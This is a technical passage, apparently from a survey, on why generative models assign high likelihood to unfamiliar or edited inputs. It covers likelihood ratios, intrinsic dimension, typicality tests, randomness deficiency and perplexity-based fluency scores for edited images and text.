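If ordinary local structure inflates the likelihood of every image, dividing that likelihood by the likelihood under a second model that captures only this structure should remove the inflation. Serrà and colleagues describe such a method by Ren and colleagues (2019), who train a background model on randomly perturbed images. The score is log p(x) − log r(x), where p and r are the densities or probabilities under the original and background models. Both models must capture the background equally well, and the method has two settings to tune.

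Another possible reference is a local model, which predicts each pixel only from nearby pixels. Both models would give the smooth green fill a high score, so the difference between their scores would mostly reflect relations between distant parts of the picture, such as whether the dog's head belongs with its body. The drawback for edited inputs is that blurs and seams are also local, so subtracting the local model's score would cancel much of the evidence of an editing artefact.

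Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer a different reason why likelihood ratios help. Averaged over test inputs from q, the entropy terms cancel:

E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p)

The choice of r still matters, as the Gaussian example shows. If r is the wider distribution N(0, 4), the average log ratio is 0.32 for the training inputs and 0.60 for the narrower ones, so the narrower inputs still score higher. If r is N(0, 0.25), the averages are 0.81 and −0.32, so the training inputs score higher, as they should. Besides removing the entropy, the correction therefore needs a reference model that describes the suspicious inputs well. A compressor does this for smooth images, but not for every kind of edit.

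Both corrections proved unreliable in later comparisons. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues tested them on their own flows in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), and Kim tested them on ResFlow, a flow without coupling layers. The table gives the corrections' AUROCs.

| Training images → unfamiliar images | Tested by | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
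|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | Kim | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | Kim | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| Digits → clothing | Kamkari and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| Digits → clothing | Kim | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 |

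Both corrections raised the AUROC on the best-known failure, though the ratio's result differed greatly from the 0.912 that Ren and colleagues had reported. But they also lowered every AUROC that was already high, sometimes to worse than guessing. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that such methods overfit to the well-known failures because researchers often leave the easy pairs out of their comparisons. This is a serious weakness for checking edits, since one test set may contain both edits that remove detail and edits that add it.

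### High density in a tiny volume

Outliers with high likelihoods can occupy so little volume that models never generate them. Kamkari and colleagues link this small volume to the simplicity of the images. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways it can change while staying on the data manifold. Among images of one flat colour, for instance, an image can vary only in its amounts of red, green and blue, so its local intrinsic dimension is 3.

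They illustrate this with a model in three dimensions. Nearly all of its probability lies around a thin sheet, which is wide in two directions and very thin in the third. The rest lies around a distant thread, which is long in one direction and very thin in the other two. Suppose the wide directions have a standard deviation of 1, the thin ones have a standard deviation of 10⁻⁸, and about one sample in a million comes from the thread. The density at the centre of the thread is still about 100 times that at the centre of the sheet. Density is therefore misleading here, but the local intrinsic dimension distinguishes the two regions because it is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread.

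Their correction accepts an input only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension each exceed a threshold. For a flow, which maps Gaussian points to images, they estimate the dimension by counting the independent directions in which a small step from the Gaussian point noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and compute the gradient of the log-density at each noisy copy. These gradients point back towards the manifold, at right angles to it, so the number of independent directions among them is the number of dimensions the manifold lacks. They subtract this number from the total number of dimensions in the image space to get the estimate.

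With flows, this correction raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 0.073 to 0.951 for clothing against digits. For CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces, it raised the AUROC only from 0.391 to 0.655. Unlike the other corrections, it did not reduce performance on the pairs where plain likelihood already worked.

That last result follows partly from how it was calculated. Many pairs of thresholds give the same rate of false alarms, and Kamkari and colleagues chose the pair that detected the most outliers at each rate, which requires labelled outliers. Since one option is to set the dimension threshold so low that it has no effect, the result can't be worse than plain likelihood. A tester who has to set both thresholds using only real photographs could do worse.

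The correction suits edits that remove detail. A flat green fill can vary in fewer ways than real grass, so its dimension should be low. Painting an elephant's skin onto a cat replaces one detailed surface with another, so there is no obvious reason for the dimension to fall.

### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that models trained on CIFAR-10 are wrong to assign high likelihood to house numbers. They reason that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples. If so, house numbers have zero density under that distribution, and a perfect model would separate the two datasets completely using likelihood alone.

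They show that a very small model error would be enough to make unfamiliar images more likely than real ones. Suppose there are a million real images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones with a true probability of zero. A slightly wrong model moves 1% of the total probability from the real images to the unfamiliar ones. Each real image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each unfamiliar image one in a million. The model now gives every unfamiliar image a higher probability than any real one, although it still generates real images 99% of the time. Its average log-likelihood on real images falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. With only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability would have the same effect, and the average would change by just 0.0001. Neither the quality of a model's samples nor its likelihood on new real data would reveal such errors.

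On this view, a likelihood ratio helps because the two models make similar errors, which cancel. A more direct remedy is to train the model to assign lower likelihood to known outliers. Zhang and colleagues did this with PixelCNN++ and found that it did not reduce the likelihood of real images. But this training requires examples of the outliers. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score can detect every possible kind of outlier.

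One of their examples resembles a test with rare combinations. It has two independent features, each following a standard Gaussian. Flipping the sign of the second feature whenever the two signs differ makes the signs always agree, whereas they agree only half the time in the original data. The density depends only on a point's distance from the centre, which the flip doesn't change, so even a perfect density model would separate the altered points from the originals no better than guessing.

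Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the two supports do not overlap, but disagree that poor fit is to blame. Their flows gave some outliers higher likelihoods than they gave their own samples. A flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples, so the ranking can go wrong without any estimation error. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because Zhang and colleagues' argument relies on the true density of the outliers being zero, and a flow gives every image some positive density.

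### Dependence on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) raise a more general objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how volume is measured. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an input but stretches some regions and squeezes others.

Take a quantity x that follows an exponential distribution, with density e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0. Large values are rare, so a density threshold would flag them. Now record the same data as y = e⁻ˣ, which lies between 0 and 1. To get the density of y, divide the density of x by the rate at which y changes with x:

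p(y) = e⁻ˣ / |dy/dx| = e⁻ˣ / e⁻ˣ = 1

The density of y is the same everywhere, so a density threshold can no longer separate common values from rare ones. If the data are recorded as w = e⁻²ˣ instead, the density becomes e⁻ˣ / (2e⁻²ˣ) = eˣ / 2, which is highest for the rarest values of x.

| Value of x | Density of x | Density of y = e⁻ˣ | Density of w = e⁻²ˣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 1 | 0.553 |
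| 5 | 0.0067 | 1 | 74.2 |

The probabilities do not change. The chance that x exceeds 5 is 0.67%, and so is the chance that y is below e⁻⁵. But the ranking by density reverses completely in this example.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under broad conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can alter how a density ranks inputs. If a density is positive throughout a convex region, an invertible map can reshape it to match almost any positive score. In two or more dimensions, such a map can even exchange the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Ordinary differences in how images are made could also change the rankings, because pixel values depend on the camera's sensor, its processing and the method of shrinking the picture. For example, two laboratories that stored the same photographs with different brightness curves could get different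 rankings even if both had perfect density models.

A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. It also makes explicit the tester's guess about what anomalies look like, which is the reference distribution in the denominator. A plain density threshold is equivalent to a ratio whose reference is uniform in whatever coordinates are in use. For edited inputs, a tester can often make a better guess because the editing procedure is known.

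Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that an invertible map cannot give positive density to a point whose density is zero, so inputs outside the support remain recognisable in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that practical models spread some density over the whole space, and that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data would make the density positive everywhere.

Coordinates can't be the only cause of the anomaly. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling those values does not change their probabilities. Yet it also assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete data, but they point out that related choices still matter there, such as how a language model splits text into tokens.

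### Which explanations conflict

Several of these explanations are compatible. Entropy gives simple images an advantage, and the flows' reliance on neighbouring pixels keeps the divergence too small to cancel that advantage. The models never generate such images because the regions they occupy have tiny volume. Kamkari and colleagues describe their account as complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues, since the geometry explains how a misplaced density peak can exist and the architecture may explain why it falls on real outliers. An architecture that favours local structure is also a plausible source of the estimation error that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath describe.

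The main disagreement is over whether a perfect model would still fail. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, like Le Lan and Dinh, hold that it could. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath hold that it would not, as long as the outliers lie outside the support of the training distribution. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may contribute, because under a perfect model the divergence in their equation would be infinite for such outliers and their average log-likelihood would be minus infinity, which does not happen with real models.

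The assumption about the support is reasonable for house numbers but much weaker for edited inputs. Large photograph collections contain some blurred pictures and plain backgrounds, and if an editor changes three words in a review, a real reviewer could still have written the result. When an edited input stays within the support, even a perfect model can give it too high a likelihood, for the reasons the Gaussian and exponential examples illustrate. Better generative models would therefore not fully solve the problem for testers, even if Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath are right about the original anomaly.

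### Likelihood computed on embeddings

If local pixel statistics cause much of the problem, computing the likelihood of an embedding instead of the pixels should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with embeddings from EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier. The flow's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers was 0.73, well short of perfect but no longer below chance. The embeddings had 1,792 values, more than half as many as the images, so having fewer dimensions is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

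In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue from larger tests that likelihood is not inherently flawed. They trained diffusion models on embeddings of ImageNet photographs and computed likelihoods with the probability-flow equation. The table compares the average AUROC of these likelihoods over four collections of unfamiliar images with that of a simpler score based on distance to nearby training embeddings.

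| Encoder that produced the embeddings | Likelihood | Distance to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d, trained with labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE, trained without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |

The likelihood's AUROC changed by more than 0.3 with the choice of encoder, but by less than 0.07 with the choice of score. With MAE embeddings, the AUROC was only 0.414 on one of the four collections, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. One would expect this from Le Lan and Dinh's argument, since choosing an encoder is much like choosing coordinates. The likelihood works well in a good representation, but mostly because of the representation.

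Ding and colleagues also varied the size and training of their diffusion models on DINOv2 embeddings. The models that fitted the ImageNet embeddings better also detected unfamiliar images better. By contrast, Just and Ghosal had found that a larger flow trained on pixels could do worse than a smaller one. Reducing estimation error therefore seems to improve detection once the representation is suitable.

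Embeddings can also omit traces of editing. An encoder trained to recognise objects may discard a faint seam or a slight blur, which then can't affect the embedding's likelihood but may still affect the model under test.

Evidence from tabular data also supports the importance of local correlations. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) applied a flow to 47 tabular datasets, most of which have fewer than 100 columns and weaker correlations than images. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared, and they conclude that the anomaly is rare in such data. Their definition lowers the count, because it includes a failure only when enough other methods do clearly better. On a dataset called yeast, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but they did not count this as a failure because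 only seven of the 13 other methods beat it, one of them by just 0.0002.

They also tested text embeddings, with weaker results. The AUROC was 0.76 and 0.65 for two collections of news articles, 0.62 for Amazon reviews and 0.50 for IMDb film reviews. No other deep-learning method in the comparison exceeded 0.54 on the film reviews, so the flow was not unusually bad. But a tester could not rely on this score to check edited reviews like those in the earlier examples.

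Kim tests the entropy explanation by changing the entropy directly. In one experiment, adding Gaussian noise only to the house numbers lowered their likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the AUROC was close to 1. This supports the view that the original ranking depended heavily on the simplicity of the house numbers. It also means an editing tool that leaves faint noise could make a sensible edit look highly unnatural.

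A tester can't add noise only to outliers without already knowing which inputs are outliers. Kim's method therefore compares each test image's embedding with those of the training images and finds the highest cosine similarity, λ, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. It adds noise with a standard deviation proportional to 1 − λ, so images unlike any training image get the most noise. The score is the likelihood of the noisy image. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, this raised ResFlow's AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992.

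However, replacing the image entirely with the same kind of noise gave 0.994, and using λ alone, without a generative model, gave 0.995. The flow's likelihood mostly measured how much noise the method had added, which the embeddings had already determined. Kim does not claim that the method is better than λ alone.

To test whether the flow's likelihood contributed to the combined score, Kim replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.76. With a flow trained on house numbers and tested on three sets of unfamiliar photographs, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.82, so the likelihood did contribute. But on the same three pairs, likelihood without added noise had scored at least 0.995. When the similarity signal was weak, adding noise destroyed much of the useful information in the likelihood.

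## Typicality and randomness as definitions of a natural input

The corrections to likelihood all adjust an existing score. Another approach starts by defining what it means for an input to look like a draw from the training distribution, P. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from P. A handwritten digit is therefore realistic if P is a distribution of handwritten digits, but not if P is a distribution of natural photographs. Theis considers three ways to make "plausible" precise (high probability, typicality and randomness) and argues that only randomness works.

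### The most probable sequence

Theis's counterexample to defining natural inputs by high probability is a program that simulates a slightly biased coin. Suppose it writes a thousand digits, each 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The most probable sequence is all 1s, which is over 300 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 510 1s. But anyone seeing a thousand 1s would suspect a bug. The chance of that output is about 10⁻²⁹², whereas the sequences with exactly 510 1s have a combined probability of 2.5%. The cartoons that Karczewski and colleagues found in the high-density regions of diffusion models are a similar case.

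Counting the 1s would expose this bug, but a good definition has to settle which improbable features count as evidence. A tester might reject a sequence with 1s in all the even places and 0s in all the odd ones, because the chance of this is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Every other sequence is roughly as improbable, so a tester who checked for each of them in this way would reject everything.

### The typical set

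The typical set contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H, within a tolerance ε:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

Information theorists define the typical set for sequences of independent draws and divide −log p by the length of the sequence. As the sequence gets longer, the probability that it falls in the set approaches 1 for any tolerance above zero. For a single input with many independent dimensions, the dimensions take the place of the draws.

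Consider a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, where each coordinate independently has mean 0 and variance 1. In nats, its negative log-density is:

−log p(x) = 918.9 + ‖x‖² / 2

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of x, its distance from the mean. The squared norm is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 44.7. A sample therefore has a norm near 31.6. Its negative log-density is usually near 1,418.9, with a standard deviation of 22.4.

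Halving every coordinate of such a sample reduces the norm to 15.8 and the squared norm to 250. If the coordinates were pixel values measured from mid-grey, this would halve the picture's contrast. The log-density rises by 375 nats, so likelihood alone would rate the halved vector as more natural than the original. However, the new log-density is about 17 standard deviations above the usual value, and the chance of drawing a vector so close to the mean is below 10⁻¹³⁸. A typicality test correctly rejects the halved vector because it rules out densities that are too high as well as those that are too low.

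### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the definition into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images to estimate the entropy.
2. From real images held out of training, draw 50 random batches of M images, with replacement.
3. Average −log p(x) over each batch and record how far the result is from the estimated entropy, in either direction.
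4. Take the 99th percentile of these distances as the threshold.
5. Compute the same distance for the test batch, and reject the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

In principle, the entropy in step 1 should come from the model's own samples, but this estimate worked worse. With it, a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing did not reject any batches of letters, even when each batch had 25 letters.

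Larger batches help because averages vary less than individual values. Suppose real images average 3.5 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6, while unfamiliar images average 2.5. For single images, the threshold is about 1.55 from 3.5, so the average unfamiliar image, which is 1.0 away, passes. For batches of ten, the threshold falls to about 0.49, and the test rejects nearly every unfamiliar batch.

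The results depend on batch size in the same way. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected when it wrongly rejected at most 5% of batches from the model's own dataset.

| Model | Training images → unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
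| Glow | Clothing → digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN | Clothing → letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last row shows a failure that larger batches cannot fix. Under that PixelCNN, letters and clothing had almost identical likelihood distributions. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces had a similar problem. The average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new faces was, so any threshold that rejected CIFAR-10 would also have rejected the new faces.

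A tester could judge an editing procedure as a whole by applying the test to a batch of inputs edited that way. But if some edits smooth the image and others add noise, their effects on the average could cancel. Testers also often need to judge each input separately. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses the same statistic on single images and describes this as the most difficult scenario. *SCOPED* (2025) also applies typicality to single inputs, with a threshold calibrated on in-distribution data.

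Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, measured how well typicality works on single images, using a continuous normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. Typicality raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 with plain likelihood to 0.790, but lowered it for celebrities' faces from 0.496 to 0.421. The likelihoods of faces overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images but varied less, so faces tended to be closer to the average likelihood than real CIFAR-10 test images were. Typicality ranked real CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds as the most unusual.

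Another test used CIFAR-10 photographs altered with 19 kinds of corruption, which is closer to how a tester edits inputs. Typicality corrected the worst errors of likelihood, raising the AUROC from 0.19 to 0.69 for lowered contrast and from 0.20 to 0.68 for Gaussian blur. But its AUROC was only 0.44 for JPEG compression and 0.46 for elastic warping, both worse than guessing.

### Typical inputs that look nothing like samples

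Typicality fails as a definition of a natural input when the inputs are fair coin flips. Every sequence of N flips has probability 2⁻ᴺ, so −log₂ P(x) always equals the entropy, N. Every sequence is therefore in the typical set, including one with nothing but heads. As Theis points out, 0000000000 seems less realistic than 1100010100 as a record of coin flips, but typicality does not distinguish them.

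The Gaussian has a similar problem, because typicality constrains only the norm. In 1,000 dimensions, the vector whose coordinates are all 1 has a squared norm of exactly 1,000, so its negative log-density equals the entropy and it gets a perfect typicality score. But in a real sample, the average of the coordinates is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and usually about half of the coordinates are negative. Theis notes that adjusting an image to make it typical of such a Gaussian would change only its contrast. Its pixels would remain as correlated as before, although a real sample looks like random noise.

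The great majority of typical sequences could be unrealistic, even though the typical set is small enough to be useful for compression. A program can store a sequence as its index in a list of the typical set, which takes few more bits than the entropy. But Theis explains that making the index slightly longer allows the set to be far larger. For example, if sequences of 1,000 symbols have an entropy of 0.5 bits per symbol and the tolerance is 0.01 bits per symbol, the typical set can have up to 2⁵¹⁰ members. That is 1,024 times 2⁵⁰⁰, but the index is only ten bits longer.

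A stricter criterion, strong typicality, requires each symbol to appear about as often as P predicts. This rules out a long run of 0s from a fair coin but not the alternating sequence 010101…. It is also hard to apply to images. Theis shows that if a whole image counts as one symbol, the criterion reduces to the image's probability. If each patch counts as a symbol, the criterion ignores how the patches fit together.

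Typicality is thus at best a necessary condition for a natural input. It may not even be necessary for varied collections, as the real photographs with plain backgrounds show.

### Randomness deficiency

Theis argues that a tester who wants to know whether x came from P needs the probability of P given x, which depends on what else could have produced x. Probability and typicality under P are the wrong measures because they describe how x would behave if it came from P.

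Suppose there is a 1% chance that a coin-flipping program is broken and always writes 0. A working program has a 1/1,024 chance of writing ten 0s in a row. By Bayes' rule, seeing ten 0s in a row raises the chance that the program is broken from 1% to about 91%.

Now suppose the output is 1100010100. A program that always wrote this sequence would explain it, but there is one such program for each of the 1,024 possible sequences, and no reason to expect this one. If we split the 1% equally among these programs, the chance that the program is broken stays at 1%. An improbable feature is therefore evidence against P only if some reasonably simple alternative predicts it.

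To cover every alternative at once, Theis uses a mixture that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1960:

S(x) = Σ πₙ Qₙ(x)

The sum runs over all the distributions Qₙ that a computer program can implement, and the weights πₙ can favour distributions with shorter programs. The score is the log-likelihood ratio log S(x) − log P(x), which is higher for less natural inputs. Up to a bounded constant, −log₂ S(x) equals the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. This gives:

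U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

Researchers in algorithmic information theory call this quantity randomness deficiency, and Theis calls it a universal critic. In machine learning, a critic is a function that scores how unrealistic an input is, and developers usually train it against a particular image generator. U, by contrast, depends on P but not on whatever produced the input.

The table applies U to sequences from a fair coin. The values of K are illustrative, since they depend on the programming language.

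| Sequence | −log₂ P(x) | K(x) | U(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 1100010100 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 1,000 zeros | 1,000 | 15 | 985 |
| 1,000 irregular digits | 1,000 | 1,010 | −10 |

A short program can print a thousand zeros, but a program that prints an irregular sequence has to contain the whole sequence. U also solves the problem of the biased coin. A thousand 1s have the lowest possible −log₂ P(x), about 971 bits, but their K is so much lower that U is still above 900.

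The same reasoning applies to images, where U flags both a uniform grey square and random noise. Under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the grey square has a high likelihood and takes about 1,800 bits in total. A program that fills a square with one shade of grey might need a few hundred bits, so U would exceed 1,000. Random noise takes about 48,500 bits under the same model, but a program can list the pixel values in about 24,600, so U is at least about 23,900.

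U also has a fixed scale, unlike likelihood. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) defines a critic as any score δ for which the average of 2^δ(x) over draws from P is at most 1. A draw from P therefore scores C or more with probability at most 2⁻ᶜ, because a larger share of such scores would push the average above 1. The probability of scoring 20 or more is less than one in a million, so in principle a tester could set a threshold without any reference data if P were known exactly.

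### Batches and compression theory

Evidence that is too weak to show in one input can add up over many. Theis extends U to batches by requiring a single alternative to explain every input. If the alternative is Q, the average score per input in a batch of B is at least:

KL(Q ‖ P) − (1/B) × log₂(1/π_Q)

The divergence is the average evidence that each input provides against P, and the other term is the length of Q's description divided by the number of inputs in the batch. Suppose an editing tool leaves a faint trace that provides 5 bits of evidence per image and takes 200 bits to describe. For a single image the bound is 5 − 200 = −195 bits, which guarantees nothing. For 100 images it is 5 − 2 = 3 bits per image, or 300 bits in total, which is overwhelming evidence. An editing artefact could therefore be undetectable in any one image but obvious across the whole test set.

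Hamdi and colleagues used universal critics to address a puzzle in compression theory. Theorists had required the distribution of decompressed images to match that of the originals. Meeting this standard as efficiently as possible requires the compressor and decompressor to share a string of random bits that can be much longer than the compressed file, yet no practical system seemed to need one. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, point out that this standard does not define realism for an individual image, although people judge images one at a time.

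Hamdi and colleagues replaced this requirement with a bound on the average score from every computable critic as the data sequences get longer. One such critic checks the longest run of 1s, which for n fair coin flips is usually close to log₂ n, or about 10 for 1,000 flips. When people make up random sequences, their runs are too short. A sequence can have the right frequency of every short pattern and still fail this check.

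They proved that compression can satisfy all these critics without shared randomness, unless the critics examine impractically large batches. Shared randomness can become necessary only when the batch size grows exponentially with sequence length. If the batches are large enough, satisfying the critics becomes equivalent to matching the whole distribution.

### Objections and practical approximations

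The main objection to U is that no algorithm can compute K for every input. To find the shortest program, one would have to run all the shorter candidates, but some never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. Theis accepts this and offers U as a guide for designing and judging practical scores.

K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant could be hundreds of bits, which hardly matters for a megabyte image but can reverse the ranking of two ten-digit sequences. It could also reverse the ranking of short edited sentences.

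U can also be too strict. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, so U would reject the idea that they came from coin flips, even though they pass ordinary statistical tests. Theis describes a low U as sufficient but not necessary for an image to look realistic. A classifier, like a person, might respond normally to an input with a regularity that only U would detect.

The compressor-based correction of Serrà and colleagues approximates U by replacing K with the size of the compressed file. That file can be much longer than the shortest program but not much shorter, so the approximation can miss unnatural inputs that U would detect. When Bomatter and colleagues trained their flow on faces and tested it on house numbers, the PNG version of the correction again did worse than plain likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.179.

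Theis finds another approximation in a method that builds three-dimensional scenes from text prompts. It adjusts the scene until views of it are probable under a diffusion model given the prompt. This alone produces blurry scenes. Strong classifier-free guidance, which also pushes the views away from images that are probable regardless of the prompt, improves the results. Theis notes that the model's distribution without a prompt is a mixture over all possible prompts, so it plays a role similar to S(x). This plausibly explains why guidance helps, but Theis did not test it experimentally.

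A third approach tests for randomness directly. An accurate model should compress a natural input into bits that look like coin flips, and an accurate flow should map the input to values that look like independent Gaussian noise. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a white noise test based on this idea generally did better than likelihood tests, including two-sided ones.

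Bomatter and colleagues use two such checks. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how closely the values in the noise pattern follow a standard Gaussian. The second check tests for correlations by dividing the standard deviation of the pattern's power spectrum by its mean, which gives about 1 for white noise. The vector of 1,000 ones, which has a perfect typicality score, fails both because its values are all identical and its ratio is about 32. The final score is the higher of the two results after each is converted to a percentile among real images.

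This score had an AUROC of 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for faces. Over the 19 corruptions it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality. It was much better than typicality at detecting JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.44) but worse at detecting lowered contrast (0.60 against 0.69). Its main weakness is that the flow does not turn large areas of constant colour into proper noise, even in real CIFAR-10 photographs. Both a smooth fill added by an editor and an untouched photograph of a bird against a clear sky would therefore probably score badly.

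## Perplexity of edited text

For edited text, testers often state likelihood as perplexity, which averages over the tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 20 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity is high likelihood per token, so perplexity, like likelihood, tends to favour simple inputs.

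### Rare words, length and SLOR

Suppose a language model treats each word of "They filmed it in France" as one token and gives the five words probabilities of 0.02, 0.005, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.02. Their product is 8 × 10⁻⁸, whose natural logarithm is −16.34. The average per word is −3.27, so the perplexity is 26.3.

An editor now replaces "France" with "Zimbabwe", to which the model gives a probability of only 0.0002. The perplexity rises to 66.0, although the sentence is as fluent as before. Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2020), in *GenAug*, use these two country names to illustrate the problem. To correct for it, they use the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which they credit to Kann and colleagues (2018):

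SLOR(x) = (1/T) × (log p(x) − Σ log f(xₜ))

The frequency f(xₜ) is the token's share of all tokens in a reference collection. A higher SLOR means more fluent text. Suppose the five words of the original sentence have frequencies of 0.004, 0.0001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0001. Their logarithms add up to −32.46, so SLOR is (−16.34 + 32.46) / 5 = 3.22. The table compares three possible last words.

| Last word | Probability in context | Frequency | Perplexity | SLOR |
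|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 26.3 | 3.22 |
| Zimbabwe | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 66.0 | 3.22 |
| of | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 66.0 | 1.24 |

Perplexity does not distinguish the fluent "in Zimbabwe" from the ungrammatical "in of". SLOR does, because "of" is a common word overall but the model gives it a low probability after "in". The two country names get exactly the same SLOR only because the invented numbers make "Zimbabwe" a hundred times less likely than the other name, both in context and overall.

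SLOR is a likelihood ratio whose background model uses only word frequencies. It suits a tester who wants to know whether an edited sentence is good English. But if "Zimbabwe" never occurred in the training data of the classifier under test, its rarity is part of why the edited input is unusual, and SLOR removes that information.

Dividing by T is necessary when texts differ in length. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* used total log-probability to separate IMDb reviews, which are full paragraphs, from SST-2, a set of film comments one or two sentences long. With IMDb as the reference data, the AUROC was close to 0 because every additional token lowers the total, so the short comments looked more natural than the IMDb reviews. Perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.969 on the same task.

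Dividing by the number of tokens also makes small edits harder to detect. Swapping "France" for "Zimbabwe" multiplies the perplexity of the five-word sentence by 2.5. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, the same swap in a 230-token review multiplies perplexity by only 1.02, for example from 26.3 to 26.8. The total log-probability falls by 4.6 nats in both cases. When an edit barely changes the length, the difference in total log-probability is therefore easier to interpret than the difference in perplexity.

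### Fluency scores for edited reviews

*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gathers 66 studies of text edits meant to change a classifier's answer, and lists fluency among the commonly accepted requirements for such edits. It defines fluent text as grammatical, meaningful and coherent, and therefore understandable to readers. Fluency in this sense differs from fitting a particular classifier's training distribution.

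Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, want edits to be fluent so that a changed answer isn't caused by the input falling outside the distribution of natural text. Their program, MiCE, masks the words that most affect the classifier's answer, fills the gaps using the language model T5, and repeats this until the answer changes.

"Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)" measures fluency by masking one token at a time, recording how badly T5 predicts it from the words on both sides, and averaging this loss over the whole text. It then divides the edited text's loss by the original's and aims for a ratio of 1. Like a paired difference, this ratio compares each edited text with its own original.

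Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with the human edits in Gardner and colleagues' contrast set, using the 76 IMDb reviews for which the human edit also changed the classifier's answer. The average ratio was 1.01 for the human edits and 0.949 for MiCE. The human editors changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, mostly in different places. Ross and colleagues consider the two kinds of edit comparable.

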